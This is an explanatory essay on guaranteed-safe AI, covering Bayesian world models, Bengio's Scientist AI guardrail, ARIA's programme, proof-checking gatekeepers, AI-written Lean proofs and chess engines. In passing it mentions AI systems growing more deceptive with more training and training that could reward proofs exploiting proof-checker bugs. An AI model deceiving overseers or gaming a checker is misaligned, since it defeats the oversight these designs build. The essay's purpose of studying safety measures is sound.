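$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}.$$

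Here the prior, $P(T)$, is the theory's probability before anyone has seen the data, and $P(D \mid T)$ is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The result, $P(T \mid D)$, is the posterior.

Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely theories: that people always stop for it, and that they stop half the time. It then meets four people, who all stop. This outcome has a probability of 1 under the first theory and 1/16 under the second, so the theories' posterior probabilities are 16/17 and 1/17. A system that keeps only the more probable theory would conclude that people always stop. A system that averages over both would put the chance that the next person won't stop at $\tfrac{1}{17} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 3 per cent, so a cautious robot would slow down.

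This calculation takes a few seconds for two theories, but when the theories are all the programs up to some length, the sum in the denominator has far too many terms to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to approximate the posterior.

Sequential Monte Carlo starts with a population of candidate theories, perhaps a thousand. When an observation arrives, the algorithm weights each theory by the probability it gave that observation. It then copies theories with high weights, drops those with low weights, and may make small changes to the copies. As the population grows, its mix of theories approaches the posterior.

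A generative flow network is a neural network that builds a theory piece by piece, for example by adding one causal arrow at a time to a diagram. Training adjusts the network until its chance of producing any finished theory is proportional to $P(D \mid T)P(T)$. A computer can calculate that product for one theory at a time, so it never has to compute the sum over all of them. The two techniques also work together, because the trained network can guide the sampling and the samples can then help train the network.

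Both techniques use extra computation in the way Sutton recommends. A larger network or longer training brings the approximation closer to the posterior, and so does a larger population of theories. Training can also continue while the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues think this method could reach Level 2 on its own and Level 4 with extra checks.

However, more computation only brings the system closer to the posterior, which can still be far from the truth. In the example, the posterior probabilities are exactly 16/17 and 1/17, and a larger computer can't improve on them. If people actually stop except when they are wearing headphones, the robot needs a theory that includes headphones and data that include people wearing them.

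The choice of prior matters just as much. In the online discussion of the paper, the critic of its world-model plan doubted that Bayesian methods would handle unfamiliar situations better than a small group of ordinary networks. He expected similar mistakes if the prior was the one that neural networks implicitly use. He also asked how a system that was cautious about a million theories could do anything. The defender replied that theories can disagree about details and still agree about what matters. If you pick a random building on earth, the probability that it has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door. This answers the worry about paralysis well. On the prior, the defender conceded that any practical advantage was speculation until someone had a concrete algorithm to analyse.

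### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has developed the Bayesian method into a larger proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world but doesn't pursue goals in it. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their outputs. One intended use is as a guardrail on another AI system. Before that system acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the probability is too high.

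Bengio and his co-authors claim that Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computation. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and more computation makes training more likely to come close to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computation. If the claim is right, the growth in computation that Sutton describes would help safety directly. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, which no real system reaches.

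A later version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), changes what the system reasons about by training a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probabilities of statements in natural language. A preparation stage first separates facts from claims. A web page that calls a chemical harmless enters the data as "this author wrote that the chemical is harmless", with its source and date. Whether the chemical is harmless becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor must estimate its probability. This is meant to stop the Predictor from merely repeating what people say.

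The Predictor can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can propose hidden statements that bear on it. Suppose the question is whether a worker will step in front of the robot, and the Explainer proposes "the worker has not seen the robot". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.2. It puts the probability of stepping out at 0.5 if the worker hasn't seen the robot and at 0.01 otherwise. The law of total probability then requires

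$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.108.$$

If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.03, the two answers are inconsistent, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would allow the robot to move under one answer but not the other. Training penalises such inconsistencies. Current language models have trouble even with simpler rules. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the models' judgements violated the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. The paper itself tests the law of total probability in cases where a model must infer the hidden variable from evidence.

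The safety argument for the 2026 version is about training. To cause serious harm from behind a guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are rare and that training has no reason to seek them out, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Their bound is

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

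$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some more likely than others, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. The bound relies on both factors being small, a claim Bengio and colleagues support with arguments about sparsity and what training rewards.

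They also state that the bound does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation. It treats the posterior as the standard, so even a perfectly trained Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. They specify the requirements for separating facts from claims but do not provide a complete algorithm.

The 2026 version has moved some way from the explicit, audited model of Level 3. Its English sentences are readable but lack the defined meaning of code or logic, and its probabilities come from network weights. An auditor can read the explanation for a single answer but not the whole world model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might encode beliefs that never appear in any explanation. The design makes good use of learning but gives up part of what people wanted to check.

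### Simple models and unpredictable people

Another route to a guarantee is to extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove its safety directly, with no separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues compared the rules of chess with a policy for playing it well to explain why this route may be harder.

Chess also shows why a program with a simple model can still perform well. With unlimited computation, a program could play perfectly from the rules alone by searching every line of play to the end. Real programs can't do this, so they need a way to judge positions. Deep Blue used 8,000 features for this, and AlphaZero used a neural network. Search and learning can turn a short, exact model into strong play, with people supplying only the model. Sutton should have no objection to this, but it requires a short, accurate model, and nobody has such a model of people.

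Dalrymple and colleagues handle human behaviour with nondeterminism, as in the warehouse model that limits walking speed but not direction. Such a model gives a set $B$ of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for each of them:

$$\max_{b \in B} \Pr(\text{collision} \mid b) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted risk. Suppose nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second, and the robot can stop within half a second over at most half a metre. In that time a person can cover 1 metre. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, it will have stopped before they touch, whatever the person intends. Anyone can check this calculation, and it contains no psychology.

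This works for collisions because a speed limit excludes so much. One critic asked Ammann how anyone could produce a similar bound on human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A set that included every possible reaction to a piece of advice would include disastrous ones, so a verifier would have to reject all advice. Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks guaranteed-safe AI is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but that it suits scientifically well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains.

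Within those domains, she can make do with less knowledge in several ways. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has certified a bound on the error of this approximation, so the example is evidence for learned simplifications but not yet for guarantees.

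A backup controller can also make verification easier. In an arrangement Ammann describes, the verifier shows at each moment only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, not that the main controller is safe forever. The model then needs to be accurate over only a few seconds, which is much easier than predicting a whole shift. The model still has to be right about the backup controller, but engineers can keep that controller simple.

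Ammann's reply to Dickson's virus example is more ambitious. She asks only whether the virus can get into human cells, which is a much smaller problem than the impossible one of simulating the virus and the body over years. A computer would compare every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and it covers only viruses, so a DNA sequence that codes for a poison would need a different test. Ammann grants that the wider biological defence system she would build around this test is beyond current capabilities.

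In the same exchange, the critic complained more harshly that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and general AI when they discuss importance. He was still frustrated even though he recognized that different advocates often make the two arguments. Ammann answers that each application may be narrow while the process that produces applications is general. If AI can help experts model a power grid this year and a supply chain the next, no single model has to cover the world. This is also her best answer to Sutton, because the general method is then the one that makes the models. But it requires each new model to quickly become easier to build, and it leaves out the domains she has already conceded.

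### ARIA's change of course

The Safeguarded AI programme abruptly dropped its plan for specialised AI systems. ARIA had intended to award the £18 million as a single grant. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably select no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and they stopped.

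Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her May 2026 thesis, the programme's second, describes the cancelled work as fine-tuning, the further training of existing AI models for a special purpose. The tools that replaced it are for AI agents that write and verify formal models. One is a database that many agents could work on in parallel and that can require a proof before it accepts a theorem. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

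This can be seen as an application of the bitter lesson. The researchers Sutton describes planned as if computation were constant, but ARIA noticed how fast general models were improving and dropped a specialised project before spending the money. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the programme's tools to train their models, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of test cases. The tools would then help general models improve, and better models would make the tools more useful.

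The choice of cybersecurity looks more like a retreat. The original thesis aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect internet connections. A firewall's surroundings are largely other software and protocols, which people designed and documented, so they resemble chess more than a warehouse full of workers. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA success of this kind, in which formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Repeating that success faster and more cheaply would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI can write a good model of people, ecosystems or economies.

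The stated reasons favour the first interpretation more than the second. Dalrymple chose information technology because results arrive faster there and because he expects AI to change society sooner than he once did. Ammann adds that AI's growing ability to attack software makes defence urgent. Neither says that attempts at open-world models had failed. In her thesis, energy, transport, medical devices and scientific modelling remain later aims, and the tools are meant to cover more kinds of systems than before. Politics also contributed to the change. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient.

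But the programme is due to end in 2027, and for now it has postponed the hardest test of its approach. In discussing her plans for scientific models, she also writes that verification in more open domains, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A model of an epidemic could then pass because it doesn't contradict itself, even if it is wrong about the epidemic.

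Relying on general models carries its own risk, because the programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone having to trust them blindly. Ammann lists how much they can help as an open question, since it depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She is also unsure whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### What people still build by hand

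Even if AI writes most models and specifications, people still design the language it writes them in. In her thesis, Ammann lists several existing languages, such as differential equations and Petri nets (diagrams of how events enable one another), and warns, much as Sutton might, that "hard-coding any single one would prematurely cap the scope" of applications. She proposes a common foundation in which people or AI agents can define whatever modelling language a problem needs, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which database languages such as SQL were built. The foundation rests on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, so the approach depends on people having chosen the right mathematics. This choice is more general than building in facts about warehouses or viruses, but an agent can't model anything its language can't express, so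 a poor choice of foundation would limit every model.

People also set the top-level goals. Data about a warehouse can't show whether one injury in a million shifts is acceptable, because that depends on what the people affected will accept. Similarly, people gave AlphaZero the rule that checkmate wins the game. AI can still help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two candidates disagree. Ammann's programme plans to study how groups with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks. Bengio and colleagues, who are developing Scientist AI, are less hopeful that what people want can be stated completely and formally. To them, it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, and they compare the task to writing laws without loopholes.

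The last piece, the checker, needs no knowledge of warehouses or viruses, whether it checks a long proof or a neural certificate such as a learned Lyapunov function. Sutton's argument gives little reason to replace the checker with something learned, since it contains no theory of any domain that a learned system could improve on. But the checker has to be correct. If the one behind Ammann's database accepted one false theorem, every agent that used the database could rely on that theorem.

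## The view that only the claim and the checker need to be readable

If a small, correct program can check proofs, people may not have to read most of what an AI system produces. Under a third position, both the AI system and the proof of its safety can therefore be opaque, as long as people understand the claim being proved and trust the program that checks the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend this position in a footnote to their ranking of verifiers, which runs from Level 0 (no guarantee) to Level 10. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full proof brings that bound down to zero, relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. They argue that Level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker.

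The footnote also answers an old objection to software verification. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use it. They thought nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs of program correctness, so such proofs would never earn the same trust. Defenders of the third position agree that nobody will read these proofs, but don't think anyone needs to.

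### A gatekeeper between the AI and the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro developed the idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They would put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and whatever it can affect. People write a formal specification. The AI system can run any computation, but it must supply a proof that each output meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little compute, and lets the output take effect only if the proof is valid.

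Suppose an AI system proposes 5,000 new rules for a company's firewall, and the specification forbids any outside connection from reaching the payroll server. Nobody has to read the rules or find out why the AI chose them. If the rules let an outside connection reach the server, no valid proof that they meet the specification exists, so even a malicious AI can't supply one. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, which is the main attraction of the design.

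The proof is about the firewall rules, not the AI's own neural network. This matters because researchers can prove useful properties of small, simple networks but not of large language models.

However, the AI can still get wrong anything that the specification leaves out. For example, the new rules might cut the fire alarm off from the fire brigade, and the gatekeeper would install them anyway.

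A narrow specification can still be useful if people make the difficult judgements in advance. One of the scheme's proponents explained online that their DNA synthesiser would work from a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. The proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else, though the machine then couldn't make any harmless sequence that the board hasn't reviewed.

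A proof about software also depends on the hardware running the software correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore extend the proofs to the hardware. They would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and combine these into larger systems. A protocol would reveal any failure or tampering. The proofs would then cover the physical effects that Rowhammer exploits, but they would depend on a world model of the chip.

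### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The one that mathematicians have adopted most widely is Lean.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as $2k$ and $2m$. Their sum is $2k + 2m$. The distributive law lets us replace $xy + xz$ with $x(y+z)$, whatever $x$, $y$ and $z$ are. If $x$ is 2, $y$ is $k$ and $z$ is $m$, the sum becomes $2(k+m)$, which is twice a whole number and therefore even. To check the distributive step, the software puts these three values into the law and compares the result with the next line of the proof, symbol by symbol, regardless of how anyone thought of the step.

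Finding the proof is harder because someone has to choose the right law at each step. If 50 laws could apply at every step, there would be $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, possible sequences of 20 steps. A checker looks at only one sequence and makes 20 comparisons.

People rarely write out every elementary step of a proof. In Lean, they use programs called tactics to generate steps, and a language model can generate steps too. Lean's kernel, a separate and much smaller program, then checks every step of the finished proof. A tactic may have bugs and a language model may invent a law that doesn't exist, but neither can get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel works correctly. Proof-finding software can therefore become arbitrarily large and complicated without changing the program that people have to trust.

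A proof checker for Metamath, a language in which nearly every proof step consists of substituting expressions into an earlier statement, can be written in a few hundred lines. Lean has a richer logic, and its kernel is thousands of lines long.

Kernels also have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues formally verified much of the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant. Their paper, *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), reports that people had found about one critical bug in that kernel per year. Such bugs rarely matter to mathematicians, who aren't looking for ways to prove falsehoods. They matter more if developers reward an AI system for every proof the kernel accepts, since training could then reinforce proofs that exploit a bug. Developers can reduce this risk by running each proof through several independently written checkers, because an invalid proof would have to get past all of them. The Lean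 Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for such checkers, launched in 2026, according to Lean's own timeline.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

People accepted an unreadable proof several years before language models could write one. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

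Anyone with a computer can quickly check the possible case by going through a list of 7,824 colours. The impossible case is much harder, because a proof has to exclude all $2^{7825}$ colourings, and that number has more than 2,300 digits. But one choice of colour often forces others. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Then 12 and 13 can't both be blue, because $5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2$. The software split the problem into about a million cases and followed chains of deductions like this until each case ended in a contradiction.

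The search took about two days on 800 processors and produced a record of about 200 terabytes, which a separate program then checked. At 2,000 characters per page, the record would fill 100 billion pages and take about 190,000 years to read at a page a minute without stopping.

The claim takes one sentence to state, and mathematicians accept it. But the proof gives no insight into why colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. This may be acceptable for safety, since a warehouse worker needs to know that the robot won't hit them, not why. It is a bigger problem for engineers, because if they change the robot's brakes, an unreadable proof won't help them see which parts of the argument still hold, so they will need a new proof.

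Checking a record as large as the one in this example still takes thousands of hours of processor time, so most of the saving is in human attention. That is the right thing to save if computation keeps getting cheaper relative to expert labor.

### Training an AI system against the checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, applies the method of AlphaZero to Lean. The position on the board becomes the list of statements left to prove, a move becomes a tactic, and a win is a proof that Lean accepts. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left, and a search tries the promising tactics. Each success or failure trains the network.

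AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, but AlphaProof had few formal mathematics problems to practise on. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations changed the meaning of the original problem. This did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, but the same mistake in a safety specification could be disastrous. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each one and trained on those before returning to the original.

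People translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. However, AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

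A year later, OpenAI reported 35 points for a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean and within the normal time limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former Olympiad winners graded the answers. The more general method succeeded, as Sutton would expect, but the result also showed where human reading becomes a bottleneck. Weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had remarked that nobody could hire enough people to grade such long proofs during training. A formal checker removes that limit, so more computation can go into learning. In this respect formal structure helps a general method scale, whereas Sutton argues that encoded human knowledge hinders scaling.

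In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a narrower AI agent that would interact only with a theorem prover and train only on mathematics and computer science. One model would translate statements into formal language, another would try to prove them, and both would learn from the successes. They expected the agent to have little potential for power-seeking because it would know very little about the outside world.

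The most striking results of 2026 have come from frontier models instead. A proof from a model with broad knowledge of the world is just as valid, because the kernel checks every proof the same way. But narrow training was also meant to limit what the agent could do besides prove theorems, and a proof checker does not provide that limit.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results from Astra, a model that was not yet public. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that every result came with a Lean proof. The proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the stated computing cost as about $2,000 for all ten.

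The next large release was more mixed. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an internal frontier model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs.

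For the other 58 per cent, readers had only prose. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that his concern is with the results that have no Lean proof.

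Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. A sign error is easy to miss in a long argument, but a checker that compares symbols would reject the step before other papers could build on it.

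The size of the release caused a different problem, because experts still have to decide which results matter even when Lean checks the proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one of the thirty had a formal proof.

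A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the paper accompanying it is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), they give examples of statements in OpenAI's paper that are stronger than what the Lean code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI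 says its models may have found two different proofs.

On the third position, this is a minor problem, because the claim has a checked proof and the paper is optional. But people who read only the paper may believe they understand the checked proof when they don't. The same could happen with a safety guarantee that comes with a simple explanation in English. An auditor should treat that explanation as unverified and read the formal claim.

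OpenAI's announcement in October about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, gave experts a chance to do that. Five physicists took charge of the written proof, which was 1,147 pages long. The critical blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* says their assessments of the main result mostly checked that its Lean version agreed with the claim in ordinary language. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. So a dispute can remain even if every step of the proof is valid. A reader could notice this one without reading the proof, but needed to know a good deal about the subject.

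Mathematicians already face a similar problem, since no researcher can personally check every result they use. They rely instead on authors they know and journals they trust (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Machine-checked libraries could replace much of that trust. *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* (UA.News) reports that the company used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. People can rely on the proofs without reading them, but they still need to know that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend, since a wrong definition would affect every theorem that uses it.

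### Certificates that a network learns

Mathematical theorems require no model of a warehouse. To get from them to safety, we need claims about systems that move and are partly random. One way to prove such claims is with a function $V$ that gives every state of the system a number, roughly a measure of danger. The function must meet three conditions within the model:

- $V$ is never negative.
- From any safe state, the average value of $V$ after the next step is no higher than its present value.
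- $V$ is at least $L$ in every unsafe state, for some positive number $L$.

Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $V(\text{start})/L$.

To see why, suppose the system stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. Since $V$ never rises on average, its average value at any later time is at most $V(\text{start})$. Let $p$ be the probability that the system has become unsafe by then. The unsafe runs contribute at least $pL$ to the average, and the other runs contribute at least zero because $V$ is never negative. So $pL \le V(\text{start})$, which gives the bound.

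Suppose a machine's strain is a whole number from 0 to 100. It starts at 1, and at each step it goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. At 0 the machine switches off safely, and at 100 it breaks. Let $V(x) = x$, where $x$ is the strain. From any $x$ between 0 and 100, the average of $x+1$ and $x-1$ is $x$, so $V$ doesn't rise on average. Since $V$ starts at 1, is never negative, and equals 100 in the only unsafe state, the probability that the machine ever breaks is at most $1/100$. In this case the bound is exact.

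Now suppose the true probability of a step up is 0.51. Each step raises $V$ by 0.02 on average, so the second condition fails in the real machine, although it still holds in the model. With $r = 0.49/0.51$, the true probability of breaking is

$$\frac{1 - r}{1 - r^{100}} \approx 0.040.$$

An error of one percentage point in the model has made the risk four times as high as the certificate allows. The checker made no mistake, and the certificate is still valid for the model. The same formula gives the risk for other probabilities:

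| True probability of a step up | True risk of breaking | Bound from the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.51 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 18.2% | 1% |

The error is also hard to detect. Engineers would need to observe about 10,000 steps before the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 was twice the standard error of their estimate.

A more cautious certificate can cover a range of models. The function $V(x) = 1 - r^x$ doesn't rise on average for any probability of a step up between 0 and 0.51, and it gives a bound of 4.0 per cent for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of nondeterminism for human behaviour, and here it applies only to the probability of a step up. The new bound holds for the real machine as long as that probability never exceeds 0.51, but this limit has to come from measurements or from someone who knows the machine.

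For a real robot, researchers can train a neural network to serve as $V$, as they can for a Lyapunov function. Training penalises the network wherever $V$ rises on average or is too low in an unsafe state. Because the network must meet the conditions everywhere, not just in the training states, a checker then searches for states that violate them, adds any it finds to the training data, and repeats the process until none remain.

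Checking "everywhere" can take a lot of computation. One method divides the possible states into small cells, calculates $V$ at the centre of each, and uses a limit on how steeply $V$ can change to cover the rest of the cell. With 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and one with six has a trillion. There are better methods than a uniform grid, but for learned certificates, checking rather than learning can still limit the size of the system.

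### How much people still have to read

Sutton objected in 2001 that an AI system's knowledge can't outgrow what people can monitor and understand. Proof checking largely removes this limit for proofs and controllers. A 200-terabyte proof can establish a claim that fits in a sentence, and a controller can be any size if each output comes with a proof. In both cases, more computation can go into finding and checking proofs without giving people more to read.

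But claims can be long too. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified the seL4 microkernel in 2009, their proof ran to about 200,000 lines, which nobody needs to read to trust the result. But the specification took about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the 8,700 lines of C code it describes.

Safety claims are often worse in this respect because they include the world model. The claim that a robot is safe has the form "policy $\pi$ satisfies specification $\psi$ in model $m$", so nobody can understand it without understanding $m$. An auditor can read a warehouse model with 256 free probabilities, but not a million lines of code about an economy. With a model that large, people who must understand the claim have to do all the reading that the checker was supposed to save them.

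People could leave $m$ unread and have the checker approve it too, but only if there is something simpler to check it against. If a model were proved sound against physics, people would have to trust only the laws of physics and the checker. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, and those facts have to come from observation, as the 0.51 did.

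## Programs found by large-scale search and learning

If people have to read a world model to understand a safety claim, guaranteed-safe AI needs explicit artifacts that perform about as well as unreadable ones. Programs are a good test of whether large computations can produce such artifacts, because code is explicit and a computer can often measure how well it works. This section starts with chess engines because their developers have moved parts of the same program from code into network weights one at a time, playing thousands of games to measure each change.

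### What chess engines kept in code

A chess engine combines the rules, a search through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation of the positions they lead to. People wrote every part of Deep Blue, but they wrote only the rules and the search for AlphaZero, which learned its evaluation and its estimates of which moves are worth exploring. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading open-source engine that still had a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

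DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, also replaced the game rules inside the search with learned predictions. One network converts the board into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible move and predicts the next list. A third estimates from any list who will win and which moves look promising. The search looks ahead through these lists instead of boards. Training corrects the networks when they mispredict moves or results, but it doesn't require the lists to record where the pieces are. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method learned 57 Atari games without anyone supplying their rules.

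Strong play doesn't require an explicit world model, even in games where an exact one exists, which supports Sutton. But having one wasn't a handicap either, since AlphaZero used one and was about as strong as MuZero. An explicit model matters more for safety. Suppose we want a guarantee that an engine can't lose its queen within two moves. If the rules are in code, a verifier can list every possible reply and check. The numbers in MuZero's learned model have no defined connection to queens, so a verifier would have nothing to check them against.

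Stockfish provides a cleaner test of the evaluation, because its developers changed that part and left the rules and the search in code. On 6 August 2020, they added a small neural network as an alternative to the hand-written evaluation. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the old evaluation calculated a position's value from chess concepts that experts had handcrafted, tested and tuned. The network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which a player who is $d$ points stronger can expect to score

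$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. For a 93-point advantage, this is about 0.63. The network even won at reduced speed: Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the engine examined about half as many positions per second with it. Years of expert work on the explicit evaluation had lost to a small network inside the same program.

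Version 12, the first release to use the network by default, followed a month later. Doggers estimates its total advantage over version 11 at about 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1 (2024). That release gained up to 27 points, according to Stockfish, but it also had a redesigned main network and a second, smaller one, so we can't tell how much the removal contributed.

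Human chess knowledge has since returned as extra inputs to the network. Version 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19, released in September 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18, and version 19 gained up to 44 more, though both releases included other changes. People now choose some of the network's inputs, but training determines how much a threat matters.

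For years, Stockfish's main rival was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* uses the rivalry as evidence against Sutton, because Stockfish adopted a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's and "crushed Leela overnight". The match results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* show a less dramatic change. Stockfish had already beaten Leela by 23 wins to 16, with 61 draws, in the 2020 summer final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, shortly before it adopted the network. In the next final, with the network, it won by 18 to 9, and it has won every season since.

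Stockfish's small network also depends heavily on large computations. Developers now train it on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network has scored. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish's search examines more than 500 million positions per second. A small network may be enough partly because Leela's contributors had already trained large ones.

Stockfish and Leela both keep the rules and the search in code and the evaluation in network weights. The rules of chess are short and exact, so there is little to gain from learning them. Nobody has written an evaluation by hand that can compete with a network. But people wrote the code for the rules and the search, so chess provides little evidence about whether a computer can find good explicit code by itself.

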